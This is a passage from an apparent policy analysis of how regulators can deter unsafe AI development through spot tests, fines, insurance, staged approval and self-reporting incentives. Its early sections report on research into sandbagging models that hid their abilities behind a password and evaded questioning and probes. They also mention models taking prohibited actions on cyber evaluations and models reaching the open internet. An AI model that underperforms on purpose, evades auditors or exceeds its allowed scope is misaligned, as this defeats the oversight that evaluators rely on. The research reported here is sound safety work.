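Researchers can't calculate b from a normal test, because a flaw that the test cannot trigger leaves no trace in the results. Instead, one team plants a known flaw in a model, and another team tries to find it without being told what was done to which model. The researchers can then count the misses.

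AISI and FAR.AI, a research organisation, did this for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Such a model could appear unable to help with a cyber-attack in a test and then help a criminal with one. Their paper, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), describes a contest between a red team, which built the models, and a blue team, which examined them. AISI says earlier work at Anthropic inspired the design.

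The red team submitted five models for the final game. It had trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to do worse unless the prompt contained a password. Cedar underperformed across many tasks and Oak only on a few. The other three were benign. The game had known correct answers because the red team could use the password to unlock each model and show how much ability it had hidden. The blue team was supposed to flag a model wherever it scored at least 10 percentage points lower without the password. The red team chose the tasks to make the blue team's job hard.

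The blue team had much more access than someone testing a chatbot through an ordinary account. Its methods included questioning the model, reading its internal activity and training it further. Even so, the red team won. Two of the researchers, Jordan and Joseph, write in a summary of the paper that the blue team managed to classify only one of the five models.

The methods failed in different ways, and the differences matter for a regulator deciding what access to demand:

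- Putting questions to the model from outside did not work, because the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model well, according to the abstract of *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*.
- Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, did better but were still easy to mislead. In an earlier series of experiments, *White Box Control at UK AISI*, probes had started well and then deteriorated, by different amounts, on other planted models.
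- Further training reliably brought back the sandbagging models' full performance. But it also improved some benign models, which then looked as if they had been hiding something, according to the publications page of Sid Black, another of the researchers.

With the last method, s and a can rise together. Most models can do somewhat better after extra training on a task, whether or not they were holding back, so a regulator that treats every improvement as evidence of concealment will accuse some honest developers. The researchers suspected this problem in their own game, where the models with passwords were probably too similar to benign models whose full abilities nobody had drawn out.

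These results are a limited guide to how a spot test would perform. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* warns that it cannot supply detection rates, since it had ten planted models (five of them in a trial game) and one blue team. Both sandbagging models in the final game came from the same base model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so a method that failed on one was more likely to fail on the other. All the tasks had answers that a program could check, while much dangerous work, such as research, has no such answers. The team also knew which models were which during some of its later analysis.

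The small number of models alone would prevent a useful estimate. Under the same 95% rule, s could have been as low as 0.22 even if the blue team had caught both sandbagging models, and a could have been as high as 0.63 even if it had cleared all three benign ones.

The game gives a reason to distrust clean results from outside questioning. AISI also searched its past testing runs for overt signs of sandbagging and found none, although it found some evaluation awareness and mild refusals. This is some reassurance about clumsy sandbagging, but only weak evidence against sandbagging by a model that imitates a weaker one as well as Cedar and Oak did.

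Known real incidents can stand in for planted flaws. Anthropic searched transcripts of its past evaluations for signs that a model had reached the open internet, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The scan found all four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. Finding four out of four is consistent with a sensitivity as low as 0.47. All four also came from evaluations built by the same partner with the same misconfiguration, so they are closer to one test of the scan than to four.

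### Turning the results into s and a

A regulator that wants a defensible estimate of s needs to run a larger version of the auditing game under the same conditions as its spot tests. If inspectors will have an ordinary account and 50 runs, the testers in the trial should have the same. They should receive flawed and clean models in random order, without knowing how many of each there are. The flaws should come from several teams and several base models, because similar flaws add less evidence about s.

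Suppose the trial finds 40% of the planted flaws. How much that establishes depends on the size of the trial:

| Planted flaws | Found | 95% confidence interval for s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.12 to 0.74 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.19 to 0.64 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.30 to 0.50 |

With the running example's test frequency and saving, the smallest fine that deters could be anywhere from about $1.1 billion to $6.6 billion based on the trial of ten, and from $1.6 billion to $2.6 billion based on the trial of a hundred. Preparing a hundred planted models would take a lot of work, but many could be variants of a few open models with different training, as long as the analysis accounts for the similarity between variants of the same model.

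These intervals account only for chance. Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, because the people who plant them know roughly what testers try, or harder, because the red team in a contest is trying to win. A regulator can check against real flaws by hiring two teams that do not see each other's work. Say one team finds 12 flaws in a set of released systems, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The first team found 6 of the other's 10, which suggests a sensitivity of 0.6, and the second found 6 of the first's 12, which suggests 0.5. Teams that think alike tend to miss the same flaws, which then appear on neither list, so this method gives an upper estimate of s. The estimate is better if the teams have different training and tools.

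The grader is much easier to check than the scenarios. The regulator can run it on a few hundred transcripts that people have carefully marked and count its mistakes. AISI has published a framework for assessing AI graders, and Souly and colleagues had people review their grader's verdicts. A grader that misses one bad run in five has a limited effect. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it would lower the chance of catching the harm in 46 runs from 95% to 91%, and some extra runs would make up the difference.

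Wrong accusations by the grader are more of a problem, because they accumulate. If the grader condemns a harmless run with probability f, and one bad run is enough to fail the system, then the false-alarm rate is

a = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f at one in a thousand, a test of 46 runs wrongly fails a clean system 4.5% of the time, close to the 0.05 used earlier, and a test of 300 runs does so 26% of the time. More runs therefore raise both s and a, and a higher a raises the fine needed to deter. Having people reread every run the grader flags prevents most of these errors and takes little work, since few runs will be flagged.

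A rule that fails a system for one bad run may also be too strict to distinguish careful developers from careless ones. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had tested on its cyber evaluations sometimes tried to cheat, by taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach its goal. The rates were 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview (Axios, *AI's alarming new skill*, 2026). Under that rule, a test of 40 runs would fail both models at least 95% of the time, however much work either developer had done. For behaviour this common, the regulator has to decide what rate it will accept and set a pass mark.

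A test with a pass mark can misjudge services whose true rate is close to the mark. China's TC260-003, for example, sets a pass mark of 95% for refusals. On the minimum sample of 300 questions, a service that refuses 96% in the long run, and so meets the rule, would fail about 15% of the time by chance. One that refuses only 94% would pass about 28% of the time, which makes s about 0.72 for that service. A larger sample reduces both errors, while a stricter pass mark reduces wrongful passes but increases wrongful failures.

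Estimating a, the chance that the whole test fails a clean system, requires clean systems. By the rule of three over n, about 60 of them must all pass to show with 95% confidence that a is below 0.05. There are not 60 different frontier models to try, and nobody could certify them as clean. The regulator would have to rely on planted clean models, grader checks, and a right for the developer to have a failed test repeated on a fresh set-up. The repeat would catch faults such as AISI's misleading prompts only if a different team built the new set-up.

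## Setting the fine

Even if a regulator knows how sensitive its test is, it has to choose the fine and the test frequency together, because many combinations deter equally well. In the running example, a $2 billion fine with a test one year in four is enough to make the developer do the safety work. A $4 billion fine with a test one year in eight works just as well, since the expected fine is $200 million in both cases.

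### The case for a large fine and rare tests

Becker argued for the larger fine. Prison hurts the prisoner and costs taxpayers money for guards, buildings and food, whereas a fine moves money from the offender to the public. Apart from the cost of collection, society as a whole loses almost nothing. Catching and convicting offenders, however, takes police, judges and juries. So if offenders respond only to the expected fine, the cheapest policy is to push the probability of conviction close to zero and raise the fine enough to keep the expected fine the same.

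Suppose that each test of an AI system costs the regulator $10 million, mostly for designing the scenarios. (This figure is illustrative, like the others in the example.)

| Test frequency (q) | Detection probability (p) | Yearly cost of tests per developer | Smallest fine that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.10 | $2.5 million | $2 billion |
| 0.025 | 0.01 | $250,000 | $20 billion |
| 0.0025 | 0.001 | $25,000 | $200 billion |

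The expected fine is $200 million in every row, while the cost of testing falls by 99%. Becker thought such savings might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few criminals and punished them harshly. Governments were under constant pressure to spend less on police, and harsh punishment seemed to make up for catching fewer criminals.

The saving is small for AI. A regulator with 20 developers to supervise would save about $50 million a year by moving from the top row to the bottom one, which is a tenth of the expected harm from a single developer that skips the work. Becker's argument is stronger for tax returns or speeding, where the authority would have to check millions of people. An AI regulator with a good reason to test more often and fine less therefore gives up little by doing so.

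One reason is that large fines are expensive to impose. Polinsky and Shavell (1990), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, separate the fixed costs of enforcement from the variable costs, which rise with the number of people who commit the harmful act. Scenario design is a fixed cost. Investigating a failed test, hearing the developer's side and defending the decision in court are variable costs. These probably also grow with the fine, because a developer will spend more on lawyers to escape a $20 billion fine than a $2 billion one. It will also spend more on avoidance.

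Becker mentioned that judges or juries might be unwilling to convict. If courts overturned half of all $20 billion fines because they found the amount shocking, the expected fine would drop to $100 million. To restore it, the regulator would need a fine of $40 billion, which the courts would find even more shocking.

### Developers that dislike risk

The three rows of the table are equivalent only for a risk-neutral developer. Becker thought risk aversion strengthened his case, because someone who dislikes risk fears a rare, very large fine more than a common, small one with the same expected value. The regulator could then save on testing and also deter more people.

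That leaves out the people who pay the fine. If everyone complies and the test never condemns a safe system, nobody pays and the fine's size does not matter. But under the harm rule, some developers are supposed to skip the work and pay. *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1979) argues for less extreme fines when some people should ideally commit the act. FindLaw, a legal reference site, gives two reasons for lower fines when people are risk averse. A lower fine leaves those who commit the act with less risk to bear, and risk-averse people need less of a threat to deter them. It adds that the best fine could in principle be higher, for subtler reasons.

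The developer from the first section would save $700 million by skipping work that prevents $500 million of expected harm, and the harm rule is meant to let it skip that work. The rule sets its fine at $5 billion, with a one in ten chance of having to pay. If the developer is so averse to risk that it would pay $750 million to avoid that threat, it does the work instead, and society spends $700 million to prevent $500 million of harm. With a test every year, the same rule sets the fine at $1.25 billion, with a four in ten chance of having to pay. The risk is much smaller, so the developer might pay only $560 million to avoid it, and would then skip the work.

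This matters less for large companies than for individuals. Cristian Trout of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance firm, treats firms as typically risk neutral in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025). Shareholders who own many companies can absorb the loss from one of them. A young company with one product and one chance to raise money can't absorb a loss as easily, and neither can any company that the fine could put out of business.

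Some offenders seem to like risk, and for them the regulator should do the opposite of what the table suggests. Becker cites two studies of seven kinds of felony in the United States, which found that the probability of conviction usually affected crime more than the severity of the punishment did. In his theory, this means the offenders preferred risk. If AI developers are like that, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $200 billion fine will worry them less than a one-in-ten chance of a $2 billion fine. Felony statistics are a poor guide to companies, but a founder who has already risked everything on a new technology may not be especially afraid of a small chance of a huge fine.

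### The fine ceiling

The law and the developer's bank account both limit the fine. Suppose the developer has a worldwide turnover of $40 billion and the law caps the fine at 3% of turnover, as the AI Act does for general-purpose models. The ceiling M is then $1.2 billion, and the deterrence rule turns into a minimum detection probability:

p ≥ c / M = $200 million / $1.2 billion = 1/6.

The test finds 40% of flaws, so the regulator must test the developer with a frequency of 1/6 divided by 0.4, or about five years in twelve. If it could set any fine it liked, it would need to test only one year in four. At $10 million a test, the ceiling on fines costs the regulator an extra $1.7 million a year for this developer, which is affordable.

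Other developers may be impossible to deter. Even with a test every year, the expected fine cannot exceed s × M, which is $480 million here. If the saving is larger than that, the regulator needs a more sensitive test, several tests a year or a different penalty. The table shows how turnover changes the answer when the saving stays at $200 million.

| Turnover | Fine ceiling at 3% | Detection probability needed | Test frequency needed |
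|---|---|---|---|
| $70 billion | $2.1 billion | 0.095 | 0.24 |
| $40 billion | $1.2 billion | 0.167 | 0.42 |
| $20 billion | $600 million | 0.333 | 0.83 |
| $10 billion | $300 million | 0.667 | impossible with one test a year |

A smaller company will often save less by skipping safety work. If the saving is always half a percent of turnover, as it is for the $40 billion developer, the regulator needs a detection probability of one in six whatever the company's size. Deterrence is harder when a company's turnover is small compared with what it stands to gain. A start-up with hardly any sales might raise billions from investors by releasing an impressive model six months early. Skipping safety work would then be worth more to it than its entire turnover, so a fine of 3% of turnover would not deter it.

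Raising the percentage helps only up to the amount the developer can pay. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when it owes more than it has, because further judgments against it have no effect. A $10 billion fine against a company with $1 billion in assets has the same effect as a $1 billion fine.

### What false alarms cost careful developers

With a false-alarm rate a, the condition for deterrence is q × (s − a) × F ≥ c. For the $40 billion developer and an a of 0.05, the test frequency must be at least

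$200 million / (0.35 × $1.2 billion) = 0.48.

A developer that does all the required work then has about a one in 42 chance (0.48 × 0.05) of paying $1.2 billion in any given year. The average cost is about $29 million a year.

That is the same $29 million that came out of the first section, where the fine was almost twice as large and the tests were about half as frequent. The agreement is no accident. When the regulator sets the expected fine just high enough to deter, the careful developer's expected bill is

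a × c / (s − a),

which contains neither the fine nor the test frequency. The regulator cannot make the system fairer on average by changing either of them. It can do so only with a better test.

| False-alarm rate | Test frequency needed at the ceiling | Careful developer's expected bill per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | $0 |
| 0.01 | 0.43 | $5 million |
| 0.05 | 0.48 | $29 million |
| 0.10 | 0.56 | $67 million |
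| 0.20 | 0.83 | $200 million |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.20, half the sensitivity, a careful developer can expect to pay as much in undeserved fines as it spends on safety work. Rates like this are easy to reach. As the last section showed, a grader that wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand will fail 26% of clean systems in a test of 300 runs. If a blind spot keeps s at 0.4, a fine at the ceiling won't deter at that false-alarm rate, however often tests are run.

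A larger fine concentrates the undeserved payments on fewer developers. With tests one year in forty, the smallest fine that deters is about $23 billion, and a careful developer has a one-in-800 chance each year of being fined by mistake. Its average bill is still $29 million a year, but a developer that is fined goes bankrupt. So a regulator whose test makes mistakes should prefer frequent tests, even if it is unpersuaded by Becker's critics.

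Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (first published in 1970), counts innocent people's defense costs as a cost of enforcement and thinks the state should in principle reimburse people it accuses and then acquits. Agencies have little reason to care about these costs because other people pay them.

A developer could have the right to a second test before it pays a fine, but whether this helps depends on why the first test misses flaws. Suppose a developer pays only if its system fails both tests, and false alarms in the two tests are independent. The false-alarm rate then drops from 0.05 to 0.0025. If the test misses flaws because it has a blind spot, the second test will find the same flaws as the first, so s stays at 0.4 and the required test frequency falls to 0.42. But if it misses them because it is too short, a flawed system fails both tests only 16% of the time. The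 regulator would then have to test more than once a year, and a developer with a flawed system would have reason to request the second test every time.

### A reason not to do worse

The ceiling creates another problem if the regulator imposes the maximum for every violation, because the fine then gives offenders no reason to choose a smaller violation over a larger one. Stigler's example is a thief who will lose a hand for stealing $5 and so might as well steal $5,000. He uses this to explain why societies limit punishments, and he doubts Becker's explanation, which relies on the social value of the offender's gain.

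Consider a developer with unusually high costs. It can do all the safety work, skip only its monitoring after release, or skip everything.

| Choice | Saving | Expected harm to others | Gain if the fine is always $1.2 billion | Gain if the fine for skipping monitoring is $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do all the work | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Skip monitoring | $150 million | $100 million | −$50 million | $67 million |
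| Skip everything | $260 million | $500 million | $60 million | $60 million |

The detection probability is one in six throughout. If the regulator sets the maximum fine for every violation, the developer skips all the work, because the expected fine of $200 million is too small to deter it and skipping less would not reduce the fine. If the regulator lowers the fine for skipping monitoring to $500 million, the developer does most of the work, and the expected harm falls from $500 million to $100 million.

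A lower fine for the smaller violation can also tempt developers that would otherwise have complied. At $500 million, the expected fine is $83 million, so a developer that would save $80 million by dropping its monitoring keeps it. At $300 million, it would drop the monitoring. The best fine for the smaller violation is therefore only a little below $540 million, the point above which the high-cost developer goes back to skipping everything. The regulator does not know that point exactly, so it should leave some room for error.

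A regulator can also vary the probability of detection. Stigler expects the state to put more effort into pursuing larger crimes, so the expected penalty rises with the gain from the crime even if the maximum punishment does not. An AI regulator could run more test scenarios for help with biological weapons than for rude answers.

### Harms that no fine can cover

The calculations so far assume that a developer could pay a fine large enough to deter it. Suppose instead that the $500 million of expected harm is a one-in-2,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Even if investigators always traced the catastrophe to the developer, a fine after the event would have to exceed $400 billion to outweigh the $200 million saving. No developer could pay that, and the catastrophe might leave the authorities unable to collect it.

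**Near misses.** A legislature could impose the penalty earlier, on events that did little damage but could easily have done a great deal. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. The law would define them by criteria such as the amount of money at risk, the type of technical failure, or whether critical infrastructure was involved. Trout says earlier research on AI liability largely ignored catastrophic losses, with the exception of a 2024 paper by Gabriel Weil. Weil's remedy for such risks is punitive damages.

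Fining near misses helps because they happen more often than catastrophes. If skipping the work leads to a near miss one year in a hundred, the fine has to be $20 billion to deter, which is far less than $400 billion but still well above the $1.2 billion ceiling. For a fine at the ceiling to deter, a near miss would have to happen, and come to light, one year in six. Near-miss fines are therefore more useful as a supplement to spot tests. With tests one year in four and fines at the ceiling, the tests produce an expected fine of $120 million a year, and near misses have to add the other $80 million. They do so if a developer that skips the work can expect to be fined for a near miss about once every 15 years.

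The weakness of this approach is that a near miss often has no victim. A hospital that loses its records will complain, but if an agent plants malicious code that happens not to run, the developer may be the only one who knows.

**Compulsory insurance.** Trout proposes both this liability and a duty to insure it. The liability would be strict, meaning victims would not have to prove carelessness, and only the developer would bear it. It would also be capped, because insurers could not otherwise offer affordable cover. Trout thinks a cap much above $200 billion would mostly reduce AI development without making developers more careful.

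Insurance turns an unlikely loss, too large for the developer to pay in full, into a yearly premium. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets faces a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $200 billion loss if it skips the work, and a one-in-10,000 chance if it does the work.

| Arrangement | Yearly cost if it skips the work | Yearly cost if it does the work | Reward for doing the work |
|---|---|---|---|
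| No insurance | $50 million | $5 million | $45 million |
| Insurer that can check the work | $200 million | $20 million | $180 million |
| Insurer that cannot check the work | the same premium | the same premium | nothing |

If the work costs $100 million a year, the developer does it only when the insurer can check. An insurer that cannot tell careful developers from careless ones makes matters worse than no insurance at all, because it takes away the part of the loss that the developer would have paid. (The same applies if an insurer covers fines for failed spot tests.)

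Trout believes insurers would check, and points to nuclear power as an example. American insurers of nuclear plants pool their capacity and send specialised engineers to inspect the plants regularly. The industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, once got a utility's two top executives dismissed by sending its ignored warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator. AI developers have no body with that sort of power.

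Trout's 2025 article is more cautious. He describes insurers that underpriced policies to win customers, or that encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. He concludes that insurance is unlikely to make AI companies safer unless lawmakers carefully design the duty to insure. He says the duty should cover only catastrophic risks, encourage a single specialised insurer, preferably one owned by the developers it insures, and prevent any developer from insuring itself through its own subsidiary. His employer would presumably gain from a larger market for AI insurance, although he says it did not finance the research.

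A regulator can avoid trying to collect a fine from a bankrupt company by collecting money before release. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a scheme in which a provider pays a fee to enter the market and gets a licence whose value depends on how its system performs in tests. The regulator designs the licence so that a provider with a non-compliant system expects to lose money by entering and therefore stays out.

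Suppose a licence is worth $1 billion to a developer that passes and nothing to one that fails. With an s of 0.4 and an a of 0.05, a flawed system passes 60% of the time and a clean one 95% of the time. Any fee between $600 million and $950 million keeps flawed systems out and leaves careful developers with a profit. The fee has to be this high because the test is weak. With an s of 0.9, a fee of just over $100 million would be enough.

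Singh and colleagues prove that the scheme can sort providers perfectly only if the rule counts any random mixture of non-compliant systems as non-compliant too. Many sensible rules don't meet this condition. Suppose a chatbot must refuse at least 80% of dangerous requests about computer networks and at least 80% of those about biology. One model refuses all the network requests and 70% of the biology requests, and another does the reverse, so both fail. A provider that sends each request to one of the two at random refuses 85% of both kinds and passes without improving either model.

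The regulator can treat such mixtures as non-compliant, but this turns away some providers that meet the rule. It can instead set a pass mark for a weighted average, which has the required property but lets a good score on one subject hide a bad score on another, as China's pass mark for answers does. For rare and severe flaws, that weakness is worse than turning away a few good systems, so the regulator would do better to treat the mixtures as non-compliant.

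Singh and colleagues tested the scheme on image classifiers that tell waterbirds from landbirds. The fee was 15 units and the licence could pay at most 250. A model that often judged the birds by the background of the photo never earned its fee back, whereas a model trained to cope with unusual backgrounds earned the maximum. The experiment shows that the accounting works when the regulator already knows which shortcut to look for, but a regulator testing for a new kind of flaw doesn't know this.

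**Restricting the model.** The last resort is to take the model off the market, which the Commission can already do in the EU. Lost sales do not count towards the ceiling on fines. Suppose the developer earns half of its $40 billion turnover from one model, and a quarter of that half from EU customers. If the model were suspended in the EU for three months, the developer would lose $1.25 billion in sales, slightly more than the maximum fine, although its lost profit would be smaller.

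A fine transfers money, but when a regulator suspends a model, nobody receives what the developer loses, and customers lose the service too. In Becker's accounting, this puts suspension in the same group as prison. It makes sense for a regulator to use fines up to the ceiling before it uses suspension as a punishment. If the flaw is still there and dangerous, though, the regulator also has reason to suspend the model to stop the harm.

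### Developers that think the risk is small

How well a fine deters a developer depends on how much the developer expects to pay. If the developer in the running example believes that skipping the work leaves a dangerous flaw only one time in five, it counts only one-fifth of the expected fine. At the ceiling, with a test frequency of 0.42, that is $40 million, and the fine would have to rise from $1.2 billion to $6 billion to deter it. With a $1.2 billion fine, even testing every year would raise the amount it expects to pay to only $96 million. The developer may hold this belief honestly. Trout suggests that the most successful developers are likely to be the ones that most underestimate the risks, because they are the most willing to go ahead.

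Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model this disagreement in the preprint *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. A single developer has an AI system ready to sell over two periods. Every additional user adds to a harm that falls on the whole population. Nobody knows how large the harm per user is, but the developer thinks it is smaller than the regulator does. In the first period, the developer can sell to everybody or run a beta test on a limited group. A larger group gives a better chance of learning about the harm. In the second, the developer uses what it has learned to decide whether to sell the system to everybody or withdraw it.

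Without regulation, the developer takes too much risk in both periods because it bears only a small part of the harm. In the first period, it sells to everybody when it should run a test, or it tests on too many people. In the second, it keeps systems on the market that the regulator would withdraw.

The economists then try several charges:

- **A charge equal to the harm that occurs.** This works perfectly if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk. An optimistic developer expects to pay too little and releases too much. If it is certain that there will be no harm, it ignores the charge altogether.
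- **A charge in advance, equal to the harm the regulator expects.** The developer can no longer bet that the harm will be small, but its beliefs still affect how much it worries about its own share of the harm and how much it thinks a test will teach it. The regulator has to correct the charge for those beliefs. If it asks, the developer will pretend to be pessimistic, because pessimists pay less.
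- **One charge per user, the same for every developer.** In the second period the regulator can get the right result with a charge of zero for beneficial systems and a charge that takes all the revenue from harmful ones. In the first period the same charge leads developers with different beliefs to run tests of different sizes, and most of them will be the wrong size.

Staged approval does better. In the first stage, the regulator allows a full release if uncertainty is low, or a test with a maximum number of users if it is high. After the test, it approves the system or has it withdrawn. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator, so each wants at least as many users as the limit allows and ends up exactly at the limit. The result also holds when developers cannot pay for all the harm they do, a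 case in which charging them afterward fails even if they and the regulator hold the same beliefs.

Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of a developer voluntarily choosing such a limited test.

Guerreiro and colleagues' result still leaves room for fines. They acknowledge that a charge with sudden jumps, which confiscated the revenue of any developer that departed from the right choice, would work as well as approval. Smooth charges, which rise in proportion to the number of users, fail. A large fine for selling to more people than the regulator allows has the same effect as a limit. The case for approval also depends on the regulator being right about the risk, because the model judges every outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer is the better judge, staged approval holds back good products. Guerreiro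 and colleagues accept that charges work well when developers know much more than the regulator and the two do not disagree much.

The model also assumes that the developer and the regulator both see whatever the beta test reveals, and that nobody tries to hide anything. This assumption matters more for spot tests. With the test in the running example, 60% of flawed systems would win approval. Requiring approval would still give a developer some reason to do the work, because every system would face the test and 40% of flawed ones would be refused. For a developer with a flawed system, if a refusal cost at least $500 million in delay and lost sales, the expected loss would at least match the $200 million saving without any fine. For the developer that puts the chance of a flaw at one in five, a refusal would have to cost $2.5 billion.

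Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles reached a different conclusion in the first version of the paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They found that approval alone was not enough, and favoured compulsory testing combined with liability for harm. This combination came close to the best outcome even when developers could not pay more than their revenue, and it did not require developers to ask for permission before release. By the March 2025 version, they had replaced this with staged approval.

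The 2023 and 2026 models make different assumptions. In the 2023 model, everyone agrees about the risks, and developers choose how novel, and therefore how risky, to make their systems. A regulator that can only approve or reject the finished system has too little influence on that choice, so developers build systems that are too risky. Liability corrects this by making them consider the harm when they design the system. In the 2026 model, the developer is too optimistic for liability to work properly, but its system already exists at the start, so there is no design choice to correct.

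Real developers are probably optimistic and also choose how much risk to build in, a case that neither version covers. The 2023 result suggests that a regulator with approval powers still needs a fine or liability to influence what developers build, and the 2026 result suggests that it should not rely on the fine to stop a release. Together they favour staged approval for the riskiest systems, backed by fines, though this is an inference from two separate models that nobody has proved in a single one.

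### Smaller fines for developers that report themselves

A developer often learns about a flaw before any regulator does. If the fine is the same however the flaw comes to light, the developer has a strong incentive to stay silent, since that reduces its chance of paying $1.2 billion from certainty to one in six.

The solution, which Kaplow and Shavell analysed in 1994, is to fine developers that report their own flaws slightly less than they would expect to pay if they stayed silent. Suppose the regulator tests one year in two, so the detection probability is 0.2 and a silent developer's expected fine is $240 million. If the fine for a reported flaw is $220 million, the developer is better off reporting than staying silent, and doing the work in the first place is better still, because it costs only $200 million.

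The reduced fine has to stay between what a developer saves by skipping safety work ($200 million) and the expected fine for silence ($240 million). Nobody reports if it is higher, and if it is lower a developer can skip the work, report the flaw and keep the difference, so a complete amnesty is a mistake. At the minimum test frequency of 0.42, both limits are $200 million, so the regulator has to test somewhat more often than deterrence alone requires if it also wants reports. If safety work still leaves a flaw one time in five, careful developers will sometimes have to report too, and the reduced fine must be at least $250 million for the work to be worth doing. That requires a test frequency of at least 0.52.

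A developer that reports a flaw can repair it at once, while a test might not have found it for years. The regulator saves the cost of proving the flaw and learns about kinds of flaw that its scenarios do not cover. But the regulator must keep testing, since developers report only because they fear the tests.

Once a developer learns that it faces a test this year, its chance of being caught rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and the expected fine for silence becomes $480 million, so it would rather report and pay $220 million. If developers can wait until then to report, most will, and in years without a test the flaw will stay in place and the regulator won't know about it. The reduction for reporting should therefore end when the regulator announces a test or someone outside the company discovers the problem, and it should shrink with each week that the developer knew about the flaw and didn't report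 it.

Current laws set deadlines for reporting incidents but offer little reward for meeting them. A developer that fails to report an incident in California or New York risks a penalty of at most $1 million for a first violation. If a report could lead to a penalty of hundreds of millions in the EU, a company that considered only the money would not report and would risk the $1 million.

If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, it will have to decide how much to reduce their fines for disclosing the summer's break-outs. Some of those incidents had outside victims and might have become public anyway, so disclosing them deserves a smaller reduction. Credit matters more for the incidents that Anthropic found by searching its own old transcripts. If the company is fined as much for those as it would have been had someone else found them, other developers will have good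 reason not to search.

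## Deciding how often to test and whether to give notice

The calculations so far assume that the regulator picks a test frequency and keeps to it, which may be hard. Once the threat of a fine has persuaded every developer to do its safety work, each further test costs $10 million and finds nothing, so a regulator short of money will be tempted to stop. Developers can foresee this, and if they expect testing to stop, they will skip the safety work, which makes testing worthwhile again.

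### The inspection game

Game theorists call this problem the inspection game. The developer wants to do the safety work only if a test is coming, and the regulator wants to pay for a test only if the developer is skipping the work. If both choices are predictable, one side would gain by changing its choice. The only stable outcome is for both to choose at random, each with odds that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

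The developer is indifferent when the expected fine equals its saving, q × s × F = c, so the regulator tests with frequency

q = c / (s × F).

In the running example this is again 0.25.

The developer's odds depend on the regulator's own accounts. Let T be the cost of a test, $10 million, and let G be what the regulator gains by catching a developer that has skipped the work. Suppose G is $500 million, because the regulator catches the flaw early enough to prevent the expected harm. If a share v of developers skip the work, a test brings in v × s × G on average. The regulator is indifferent when this equals T, so

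v = T / (s × G) = $10 million / (0.4 × $500 million) = 0.05.

One developer in 20 skips the work. The fine does not appear in this formula, and neither does the developer's saving.

| Change to the running example | Test frequency | Share of developers that skip the work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 5% |
| Fine doubles to $4 billion | 0.125 | 5% |
| Saving doubles to $400 million | 0.5 | 5% |
| Cost of a test halves to $5 million | 0.25 | 2.5% |
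| Test sensitivity doubles to 0.8 | 0.125 | 2.5% |
| Regulator gains only $100 million from a catch | 0.25 | 25% |

A larger fine deters developers at first, but the regulator then finds less to punish and tests less often, until skipping the work is as profitable as before. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, credit the political scientist George Tsebelis with making the inspection game famous. He used it to illustrate what he called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, the mistake of treating an opponent who reacts to you as a fixed risk, like the weather.

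G is the gain to the agency, which may be much smaller than the gain to society. Officials get little credit for a disaster that did not happen, and they may have to explain why they spent $10 million on a test that found nothing. If G is below $25 million, a test is not worth its cost to the agency even when every developer is skipping the work. The agency therefore never tests, and every developer skips the work.

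False accusations also increase the share of developers that skip the work. Suppose each one costs the agency $100 million in lawsuits and lost standing, and the false-alarm rate a is 0.05. Testing a careful developer then costs the agency an average of $15 million instead of $10 million, and that share rises to about 7%.

The same structure appears in AI training. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, train one model to solve problems and another to decide which answers to check. The checker loses reward for each check and each false alarm. In equilibrium, a harsher penalty for bad answers reduces checking and does not improve the answers. To address this, they keep changing both models' rewards as the models adapt. In programming tasks with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced confident wrong answers by up to 52% compared with the best alternatives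 they tested. A regulator has much less freedom because it cannot change the fine and its own budget every few weeks.

### Binding the regulator

The problem disappears if the regulator can commit to a testing frequency in advance and keep to it even when tests find nothing. If it commits to a frequency slightly above 0.25, every developer does the work. The size of the fine also matters again, because a fine of $4 billion would let the regulator commit to half as many tests.

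Commitment saves $450 million a year across 20 developers. Without it, one developer in 20 imposes an expected harm of $500 million a year, an average of $25 million per developer. Testing doesn't lower this figure on balance, because in equilibrium the harm it prevents only equals what it costs. With commitment, the regulator spends $2.5 million a year per developer on tests, and the harm is zero.

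A legislature can set a minimum testing frequency in law, or fund tests through a levy on developers that is reserved for testing. The regulator can choose which developers to test by public lottery and report each year how many tests it ran. The AI Act includes none of these measures. Article 92 allows evaluations but does not require them, so the AI Office can decide each year to use its staff for other work.

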